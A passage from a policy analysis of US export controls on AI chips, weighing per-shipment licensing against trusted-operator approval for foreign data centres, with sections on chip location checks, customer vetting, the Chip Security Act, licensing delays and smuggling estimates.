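A more recent list covers chip designers. In 2024 analysts opened a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. A company that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know where the finished chips will go.

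The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that factories must presume advanced logic chips to be AI chips, which it announced on 15 January 2025 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). The presumption did not apply if the chip's designer was on a list of approved companies, which began with well-known names such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Some other designers could be exempted provisionally as "authorized" designers. For chips from any other designer, the factory had to overcome the presumption with evidence such as a transistor count by a trusted manufacturer or packaging company.

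The list provides little evidence so far on whether vetting predicts behaviour. It is less than two years old, it began with companies that few people suspected, and BIS does not appear to have published any evaluation of it. The November 2026 rule narrowed the other ways to overcome the presumption and, as Morrison Foerster notes, also affects companies that package and test chips. BIS therefore seems to have been more worried about designers outside the list than about those on it.

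Breaches are also easier to discover in chip manufacturing than in a data centre. Anyone who buys a Huawei processor can open it and identify the factory that made the parts, even years later. When a customer rents computing power, the only evidence left is the operator's own records.

### Which lessons carry over to data centres

The lesson on inspectors applies almost unchanged to data centres. All five Chinese companies had agreed to visits, but their government blocked the visits. BIS seems to have learned from this, since it made assurances from the host government part of the Data Center VEU. An assurance about "safe and secure use" is enough only if it also specifies who may enter, how soon and which records they may read. These terms should be settled before approval, while the operator and its government still have a reason to agree to them.

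The committee could skip visits in 2007 because it already knew the five companies, which had an average of 30 previous licences each. BIS would know much less about Aolani and Nscale, which are only about three years old. It could visit such operators before approving them, or require licences for their first few orders and grant the status once it had checked the results. Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed suggests that even a long record as a customer proves little if nobody has verified it.

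The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Amendment to Existing Validated End-User Authorization in the People's Republic of China* states that the authorisation for validated end-users "does not have an expiration date", so officials can let an old approval run without having to review it. Data centres need a fixed renewal date more than chip factories do, because an operator can replace its largest customer in a few weeks. Four years, the interval customs uses, is probably too long. But an annual renewal that depends on current politics would bring back the uncertainty that Samsung and SK hynix faced, so BIS should publish the test operators must pass.

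The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also revised approvals after changes at approved companies. It dropped the Cension factory from SMIC's approval because of a "material change" at SMIC, and stressed that neither company had done anything prohibited. It removed National Semiconductor less than two months after Texas Instruments bought the company (BIS 2011). The same approach would work for the sale of a data centre, which is usually public and takes months, but not for a new tenant, whose contract may be private. An operator therefore has to report large new customers as well as new owners.

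Revocation is the feature of chip-factory approvals that transfers least well to data centres, because a data centre that loses its approval can go on renting out the chips it already has. A chip factory constantly needs spare parts, chemicals and materials, all of which BIS covered in the first approvals, so losing its status soon affects it.

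## What can be checked once the chips are installed

BIS can withdraw an approval for misconduct only if it finds out that the operator has broken a promise. Critics of trusted status doubt that it would, because an operator could move some of its chips or take on a forbidden customer without officials in Washington ever hearing of it. Supporters can answer that a running chip, unlike a machine tool in a factory in 2007, can be used to help prove where it is.

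*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten methods that could be ready in about a year and groups them by whether they show where the chips are, who uses them, or what the users do with them.

| Question | Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Tracing export documents | Similar methods | Low | Low |
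| Where | On-site inspection | Yes | High | High |
| Where | Fixed video cameras | Similar methods | Medium | Medium, for setup only |
| Where | Video tours directed by an auditor | Similar methods | Medium | Medium |
| Where | Random requests to send in a chip | No | High | Medium |
| Where | Timing of network signals | No | High | Low |
| Who | Stricter know-your-customer checks | Yes | Medium | Low |
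| Who | Audits of those checks | Similar methods | Medium | Low |
| What for | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Similar methods | Low | Low |
| What for | Audits of computing supplied | No | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. Still, all three methods rated "high" only locate chips.

BIS could do much of this checking itself, but it is a small agency, and Avellar and Grunewald think it would be short of resources even with the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. They would rather have exporters and accredited outside auditors do most of it. No accreditation system exists yet, and if operators chose and paid their auditors, strict auditors might lose business to lenient ones.

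### Where the chips are

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be on site. For ordinary exports, BIS has licence applications and shipping records, which show what a company has received but not what it has now. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but the Data Center VEU programme did, which gave it a practical advantage over licensing.

Before a visit, the operator would send its inventory, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then compare serial numbers with the list. They do not have to look at every chip. Suppose an operator should have 10,000 chips and 2% of them, or 200, are missing. If inspectors pick chips from the list at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is roughly:

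1 − (share of chips present)^(number checked)

Checking 100 chips: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Checking 150 chips: 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the data centre. If 2% of the chips were missing, a random check of 150 would find a gap about 95% of the time whether the site held 10,000 chips or 100,000, so large operators take less work to inspect per chip. Small losses are much harder to find. If only 20 of 10,000 chips were missing, a check of 150 would find a gap about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 1,500 to reach 95%.

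A mismatch between an operator's list and its installed chips doesn't prove diversion, because chips break and get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If its list were a year out of date, a random check of 150 chips would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one replacement, even if the operator were honest. Inspectors therefore need the repair records too.

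Inspectors also need to know that the machines are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme had used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet and test that the equipment works. Each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so inspectors can identify a chip more reliably by switching it on and checking its key than by reading its label.

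Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones. The operator can install fixed cameras, as nuclear sites do for international inspectors, or its staff can carry a camera and follow an auditor's instructions. The operator could fake either kind of footage with AI-generated video, though unpredictable requests from the auditor and cameras that film each other make this harder.

BIS could also pick a few serial numbers at random and give the operator a day or two to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. Chips that arrive by such a short deadline were probably already in the country. If BIS asked the operator in the example for ten chips a month, it would have about a 91% chance of picking a missing one within a year. The embassy or consulate would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already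 swap out faulty chips. But their evidence comes from older chip models, and removing one chip from a 72-chip Blackwell rack may be more disruptive.

The cheapest continuous check measures how long messages take to travel. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Jakarta gets its reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 4,400 kilometres away, would need at least 44 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a congested or indirect connection also causes delay.

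Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which it plans to require of foreign neoclouds, uses the same principle. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. These are small sums compared with the $100 million Indosat paid for one order. But the check is accurate to 20 miles at best, so it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the border in Malaysia.

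Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond, so the method cannot detect diversion before installation. Someone with enough control over the network or the servers could also distort the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this but still rate the method "high", which they define as difficult for even well-resourced, state-linked groups to evade. That rating seems generous, because nobody has yet tested the system against such a group. The method is better suited to deciding which sites to inspect.

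All these methods check sites that the operator has declared. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared facilities and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments might enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect a similar problem with chips. They think monitoring known sites will remain feasible as sites get smaller, but finding hidden ones will not.

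Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a survey in which the research group Epoch AI looked for large facilities and located those housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If 200 chips leave an approved site, inspectors can discover this fairly easily, but they may never find out where the chips went.

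### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported AI chips, including those that go to trusted operators. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, was partly meant to make exporting easier. According to *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. Trusted-vendor status likewise offers easier exports in exchange for better checks.

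The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026 that allowed a year. In June, Huizenga offered the US House another version as an amendment to the defence bill. It would require every exported data-centre AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country the Commerce Secretary names.

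Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The June text allows:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks using network signals;
- any other method that the Secretary considers reliable enough.

The department could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The second option matters most for trusted status. It is open to companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries and any others the Secretary considers reliable, provided the chips remain under continuous and secure control. A trusted operator could therefore meet the requirement with its own assurance, so the act would add little independent evidence about the companies that BIS inspects least.

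*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, criticises the committee's version for requiring only "periodic" inspections. An operator that knows the date of an inspection has time to prepare. However, "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the department could require them in its regulations. Rehman also points out that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after the act becomes law, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to act.

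The June text is weaker than the committee's in one respect, because it lets the department decide whether companies must report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be. The committee's text would have required the department to impose this rule. Both texts make a central record of each chip's location and user optional.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the committee's version, costing $12 million up to 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate doesn't list inspections among their duties, so companies and their auditors would presumably do most of the checking.

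Faisal reported that Senator Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill's supporters needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to add it to the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists it among the three chip bills in the text released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld describe new duties for businesses to track their chips but do not name the act. Negotiators may have changed the June wording, so operators should check whether the agreed text keeps the deadline and the option of making a statement instead of undergoing an inspection. If it keeps the one-year limit and the President signs it at the end of December, the requirement must be in force by the end of 2027.

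### Objections to built-in checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision later that month to require its own tracking software is better evidence that the technology works, at least with customers who cooperate.

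The security objection is more serious. Software that answers messages from outside gives attackers another way in, and a flaw in it could affect data centres around the world at once. The usual reply is that the software can be very simple. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing the keys securely and giving the location software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. This reply is persuasive for a program that only answers timing messages, but less so for a tool that also monitors the chip's condition, because that tool needs access to more of the machine.

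The privacy risk depends on what officials collect. A timing message carries no customer data, and the reply reveals only which chip responded and roughly where it is. A central record of the location and user of every exported chip would be far more sensitive, since competitors and foreign spies would want it. Some host countries also restrict sending data abroad. The June text would require the department to explain how its rules apply in those countries and would give the department some flexibility.

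Foreign buyers may also fear that Washington would use the same channel to switch their chips off. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or hardware changes for location checks. But it also preserves the department's other powers, so it does not ban these measures outright. A government that plans to run public services on American chips could reasonably ask for a firmer promise.

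The main alternative to location-checking software is on-site inspection, and inspectors may see far more than a timing message reveals. An operator that objects to location checks on privacy grounds should find regular inspections harder to accept. The objections are therefore better reasons to limit what the software can do, and who can see its records, than to do without it.

### Who uses the chips

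Even a perfect inventory would not have revealed INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, because no chips were missing. A timing check would have confirmed that every chip was where it should be. Both checks would also have missed the rental if INF Tech had been a front for the Chinese military.

Officials have to rely on know-your-customer checks to learn who the users are. The operator collects the customer's registration number, the names of its directors and large shareholders, its parent companies and its intended use of the chips. It then searches for these names on US government blacklists. Commercial services can trace links between companies through public filings, so an operator could run these checks now without new technology.

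Searching the blacklists is not enough for § 744.24, because a Chinese parent counts whether or not it is listed. If the Financial Times is right about Spring, an operator would have had to look beyond a Singapore company to find ByteDance. The result of such a check depends on how complete the company registers are and whether the customer tells the truth. A sophisticated buyer may hide behind a front company or a reseller.

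Avellar and Grunewald designed their stricter checks for exporters, and they note that the checks can screen a customer before a sale but not monitor it afterwards. A data-centre operator would have to screen each new tenant and repeat the checks on existing ones, since companies change owners.

An auditor can read the customer files and see whether staff asked sensible questions or avoided learning the answers. Finding a customer who has no file is harder. When an exporter ships chips, BIS can look for missing files by comparing the exporter's reports with shipping records. Renting out chips leaves no such record with the US government, so an auditor has to use the operator's own bills and its logs of who was given which machines.

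A good inventory helps here, because it shows how much computing power the operator had to sell. An operator with 10,000 H100s has 43.8 million chip-hours in half a year. Suppose its listed customers used 36 million of them and it can show that chips were idle or under repair for another 3 million:

43.8 − 36 − 3 = 4.8 million chip-hours unexplained

4.8 million ÷ 4,380 hours = about 1,100 chips running the whole time

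That is about 17 million TPP, enough to serve a Chinese customer above the 12 million limit. (The figures are invented.) The method fails if the operator falsifies its logs consistently, but the operator would also have to make its bills, bank records and electricity use match them.

Operators may also volunteer information. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could help an honest operator that has doubts about a tenant, but it would reveal nothing about an operator that knowingly serves a forbidden one.

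### What the chips are used for

The simplest check is whether a customer's stated use of the chips fits its type of business. If a small biology laboratory rents thousands of chips, the operator should ask why. An auditor who knows the country can compare the customer's statement with its accounts and registration. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low" because a front company can choose a business that would plausibly need the chips.

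A computing audit measures how much work each customer's chips did:

operations = top speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

The operator takes the number of chips and the running time from its logs. If it can't measure how hard the chips were working, it can estimate this from their electricity use or assume a standard percentage of their top speed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a customer running 700 chips for a year performs about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a customer running 7,000 chips for a month performs about 7.2 × 10²⁴. An audit would therefore show that the first customer performs more computation, although only the second exceeds the TPP limit in § 744.24.

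Avellar and Grunewald saw these audits mainly as a tool for the future, because BIS did not directly regulate remote access when they wrote. The November rule has made the audits useful now, though BIS would need to know each customer's computing capacity as well as the total work done. Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing, but they have no duty to keep them in a standard form and show them to anyone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reports twice a year. They also want cloud companies to share information, as banks do about suspected fraud, because a customer that rents from several companies looks small to each of them.

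None of this shows what the customer was computing. A Chinese company that rents chips for a recommender system, which § 744.24 exempts, could produce the same bill as one that trains a language model. How hard the chips are working may give a hint, but not proof. Koopmanschap and Barten describe proposals for stronger evidence, such as rerunning a customer's declared job to see whether the results match. Inspectors might need the customer's code and data for that, which few companies would hand over. The method is also not among the ten that Avellar and Grunewald think could be ready within a year.

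Some of the most dangerous uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may need too little computing power to stand out in usage records. If an operator promises to prevent such work, neither it nor an inspector can fully check from those records whether it has done so.

### What rests on the operator's word

| Promise | Can BIS verify it now? | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are at the approved site | Yes, with a known chance of error | An up-to-date inventory, a random sample and permission to enter |
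| The chips stay there between visits | Partly | Location software or surprise inspections |
| No customer has a forbidden owner | Partly | Complete customer files and reliable company registers |
| No Chinese customer exceeds the computing limit without a licence | Partly | Honest logs that an auditor can compare with bills and the inventory |
| Customers use the chips only as they have said | Rarely | The word of the operator and its customers |

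BIS could make the two promises about customers easier to verify without new technology. As a condition of trusted status, it could require operators to log which customer had which chips and when, and to let an auditor they did not choose compare the log with their bills. The promise about use is harder to verify, because even an honest operator may not know whether its customers are telling the truth. Where that promise is essential, as it is for a Chinese tenant that claims the recommender exemption, BIS has good reason to keep requiring a licence unless the customer agrees to much closer inspection.

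## What vetting costs and what misplaced trust costs

Officials who vet foreign operators can err by delaying an honest company until its customers go elsewhere, or by trusting a dishonest one that passes on its chips or computing power. Supporters of trusted status worry more about the first mistake, and supporters of licensing about the second. Figures exist for both, but those on smuggling are much less certain.

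### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Senator Warren compared this with the fiscal 2023 average of 38 days in a letter of 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), and linked the delays to staff losses under the present administration. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before those losses. A 43-day government shutdown also held up reviews in late 2025.

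The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one that has been waiting for 300 days does not affect it until BIS decides. Warren's letter cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

Exporters describe much longer waits. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Washington think tank CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported an average review of more than 180 days, and a third reported 300 to 390 days. CSIS recruited the companies through trade associations and acknowledges that unhappy ones were more likely to reply. Most also sell to China, where BIS has reasons to go slowly that don't apply to a data centre in Malaysia. The seven companies that did not name China as a main market had a median wait of 135 days. That figure is the most relevant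 to data centres elsewhere, but the sample is very small. The US-China Business Council (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years, but it surveyed companies that trade with China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that licences for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics, includes both this figure and the government side's response. A person familiar with BIS's work said that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is blacklisted, so these may not have been routine cases.

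A wait of two to five months therefore seems a fair guess for an operator outside China. Suppose it could rent out each chip for $2 an hour (an invented price) and its building is ready:

1,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $48,000 a day

62 days = about $3 million

135 days = about $6.5 million

An operator can avoid much of this loss if the exporter applies while the building is still under construction, but only if the exporter can predict the wait. In the CSIS survey, 85% of respondents said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales, but 54% had still lost business because of them.

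### Who does the reviewing

BIS had 101 fewer employees in April 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to the Bloomberg report. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director responsible for semiconductor licences. People at the agency also blamed Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, for insisting on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. The person who defended BIS denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog, and said a 15% drop in applications partly explained the fall in processed licences.

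More staff would help with the first problem but not the second, since a hundred new licensing officers would still send their work to the same desk. In April 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to speed up decisions. Its bipartisan sponsorship suggests that concern about slow licensing extends beyond the administration's opponents.

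Enforcement is short of people too. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million, and that its resources were "spread too thin". The unit had 25 officials abroad. A year earlier, Axios (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its officers abroad did about 88% of them. If 12 such officers worked throughout the year, each did about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a machine is in the right building but has little time to read a cloud company's contracts.

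Only 54 of these checks took place before BIS decided on a licence, roughly one for every 565 applications. In nearly all cases, then, officials judge the buyer from documents and intelligence. Trusted status should be compared with that practice rather than with a close look at every order, which licensing does not provide.

### Projects on hold

Since BIS extended licensing to five more countries on 19 November 2026, banks have also begun to ask about export licences. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that lenders are delaying loans to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and increasingly want proof of a US licence before they release money for chips. The new scrutiny affects some of the about $48 billion in lending to data centres in South-East Asia.

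A licence review can delay construction as well as delivery, because an operator may be unable to borrow until it has a licence, and officials may doubt an application from a company without secure funding. Standing approval would help, since a bank could lend against several years of approved deliveries if it did not expect a policy change to end the status.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Not all of this is a cost to honest operators, because BIS meant the rule to stop or slow large rentals to Chinese companies. The figure also covers barely two weeks, so some of the delayed business may yet go ahead. But it shows how quickly a new licence requirement affects investment, even before anyone has been refused a licence.

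### How many chips reached China

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from the cases that came to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a unit that allows different chips to be added together.

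Epoch reached the estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports alleging that chips had gone missing or been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch reduced this number because some allegations are false or exaggerated, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second starts with the number of black-market dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

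The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch puts at about 25% but could not measure. Suppose that known cases account for 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents:

If 80% comes to light: 150,000 ÷ 0.8 = about 190,000

If 25% comes to light: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

If 10% comes to light: 150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 million

Nearly 90% of the alleged total also comes from two cases, neither proven. One is Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other is the Super Micro case of March 2026, in which prosecutors allege a conspiracy to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through front companies in South-East Asia. They specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, although the indictment says most of the servers the front company ordered went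 there.

Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. Epoch cites a third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, of 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

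Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures seldom match exactly, since customs officers may classify goods differently, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by classification alone. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about a kilowatt per H100, that is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch's range, though SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year after the period Epoch covers.

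Other prosecutions have been smaller. In February, the Department of Commerce (2026) pointed to recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips. In one case that Epoch lists, Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s, and a plea deal indicates that they reached China. BIS investigations of all kinds led to 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024. These cases show that the threat of punishment is real, but the charges came after the chips had been diverted.

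Most of the alleged smuggling went through South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025, when exporters could generally ship there without a licence and BIS had not approved the buyers. The losses in these figures therefore came mainly from a lack of vetting, and are only limited evidence against trusting approved operators. They do show that many people would exploit a mistaken approval, and that a mistake can go unnoticed while thousands of servers change hands.

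BIS was also slow to name suspects. Warren complains in her letter that the bureau added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026, and she cites reports that it held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Vendors and operators search such lists to decide whom to refuse, so these delays weaken their own checks.

### What Chinese companies rent abroad

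Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies do not publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals journalists have reported, and the upper figure is roughly the world's entire rental market. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

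The known contracts are large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would total about 237 million TPP, nearly 20 times the limit in § 744.24. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so operators will have to seek licences for contracts they signed when renting did not require one.

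ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who worked from demand without seeing the first result, reached nearly the same number. If Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips and King's estimate of 670,000 rented ones are right, together they make up 48% of that total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also concludes that smuggled and rented chips are probably almost half.

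Rented chips seem to matter about as much as smuggled ones, but renting them out is poor evidence of an operator's dishonesty, because operators such as Indosat were doing what BIS's published opinions appeared to allow. The figures are a better guide to how much an operator could earn by concealing a Chinese customer now that large rentals need a licence. Tang and Tran (2026) warn in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that if Chinese companies find it harder to rent chips, some will try to buy them, which raises the demand for smuggled chips.

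### Fifty licences or one approval

Suppose that an operator is to receive 50 shipments of 1,000 chips each, and that in any review officials have a 2% chance of approving something they should have refused. (The figures are invented.) BIS could license each shipment or approve the operator once:

Separate licences: 50 × 2% × 1,000 = 1,000 chips lost on average

Single approval: 2% × 50,000 = 1,000 chips lost on average

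The average loss is the same under both systems, but the risks differ. Separate licences carry a 64% chance that at least one bad shipment gets through, but less than a 2% chance that more than three do. A single approval carries a 2% chance that all 50,000 chips are lost and a 98% chance that none are.

The harm from lost chips probably grows faster than the number lost, because 50,000 chips in one place could train a far more capable model than 1,000 could. That favours separate licences over trusted-vendor status, though the two systems would be equally safe if every lost chip did the same harm.

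The result changes if the assumptions do. Each row after the first changes one thing:

| Assumption | Separate licences: average loss | Single approval: average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every review has an independent 2% chance of error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The single review is deeper and errs only 0.5% of the time | 1,000 | 250 |
| Officials who misjudge the first order misjudge all the others too | 1,000 | 1,000 |
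| As above, but each later application has a 10% chance of exposing the mistake | About 200 | 1,000 |
| Officials withdraw a mistaken approval after ten shipments | 1,000 | 200 |

In the third row, separate licences are no safer than a single approval. Officials make one mistake and repeat it 49 times, so all 50,000 chips are at risk. This is more realistic than the first row, because a front company with convincing papers will send the same papers with every order, and officials who believed them once will probably believe them again.

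Separate licences are then safer only if a later application might reveal something new. This could happen if the orders differ, for instance because each names a different customer, or if US intelligence agencies learn more about the owners between applications. If all 50 orders are for the same building and tenants, the later reviews add little.

A single approval does better where officials can study the operator closely and withdraw the status quickly if something goes wrong. Each month of delay could mean another thousand chips. The last row still includes the loss of ten whole shipments, though the loss would be smaller if the offence were a rental that the operator could end.

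The comparison should also include delay. If each shipment waits 62 days at a cost of $3 million, 50 licences cost the operator about $150 million, compared with $3 million for one approval that takes equally long. The actual savings from a single approval would be smaller, because exporters can apply early, one licence can cover several deliveries, and a deep review would take longer than 62 days. In the fourth row, separate licences save 800 chips on average, so on these figures each chip saved costs about $184,000 in delay. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for its racks. Licensing may still be worth it, but its supporters have to argue that a diverted chip does harm worth several times its price.

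### Audits instead of applications

Officials still have to check an operator after granting it trusted status. They spend less time reading applications and more time reading reports, visiting sites and investigating changes of owner or customer. If they stop checking after the first approval, they are only hoping that the operator remains trustworthy.

The saving in applications is also modest. BIS expected that ending its approvals for foreign chip factories in China would bring 1,000 extra applications a year, about 3% of the number it processed in 2025. Applications for advanced chips may take more effort than most, so the share of staff time saved could be larger than the share of applications.

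If BIS had 100 approved data centres and visited each twice a year, and a proper audit took two officers five days (these figures are also invented), the audits would take 2,000 officer-days a year. That would occupy about nine officers full-time, more than a third of the 25 that BIS had abroad in July 2026. Outside auditors could do some of this work, but BIS staff would still have to read their reports and act on them.

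The administration's budget request suits a trusted-vendor system fairly well. It would add 370 positions to the enforcement unit and raise the number of officials abroad from 25 to 65. The licensing unit would gain only 38 positions, mainly for technical experts who would support enforcement. If Congress approves the request, BIS will be much better at checking operators after delivery but only slightly faster at deciding on applications.

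If the staff never arrive, licence applications pile up and honest operators wait, but no chips ship without a decision. Under trusted status, chips keep shipping while audits fall behind, and for a time nobody notices any harm. Trusted status is therefore unsafe when the agency is overworked, which is a strong reason for BIS not to approve more operators than it has people to audit.

### Mixed designs

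BIS could combine the two systems by giving trusted status for small volumes and requiring licences for the largest sites. If the operator in the example could receive 5,000 chips under standing approval and needed a licence for each later shipment, a mistaken approval would put only 5,000 chips at risk before another review. A small operator would need one review instead of five, but a large one would need 46 instead of 50 and save very little time.

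Small operators also have the least to lose, and a shell company could pass for one. Ten shell companies with 5,000 chips each would together hold as many as one large operator. Tang and Tran describe the same weakness in limits on rentals. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators may have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it, which would bring many harmless users under scrutiny. BIS would have to add up the holdings of companies with common owners, and finding those owners would require the kind of investigation that the small-volume track was meant to avoid.

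The AI Diffusion Rule let vetted companies exceed the limits it set on chip exports to most countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the limits as an admission that officials could not police every buyer, so they tried to leave fewer spare chips in circulation. Letting vetted companies exceed the limits makes better use of vetting, because a deep review is worth more when it covers 50,000 chips than 500. But it also makes the largest number of chips depend on a single decision.

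The rules could also vary by type of chip. Tang and Tran report that experts discussed a "tiered" cloud, with strict customer checks and location limits for the most advanced systems and easier access to older ones. The experts thought this feasible for data centres abroad, because BIS can attach the conditions to the export. BIS would have to revise the tiers as chips improved, and a customer with enough older chips could still match the computing power of a smaller number of new ones.

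Dividing by customer fits the evidence better. An operator could receive chips under standing approval but need a licence to serve the tenants that worry BIS, whatever the size of the site. Section 744.24 already works this way for Chinese customers above the threshold. Officials would then spend their time on the contracts most likely to cause harm, though they would depend on the operator to identify and report those customers.

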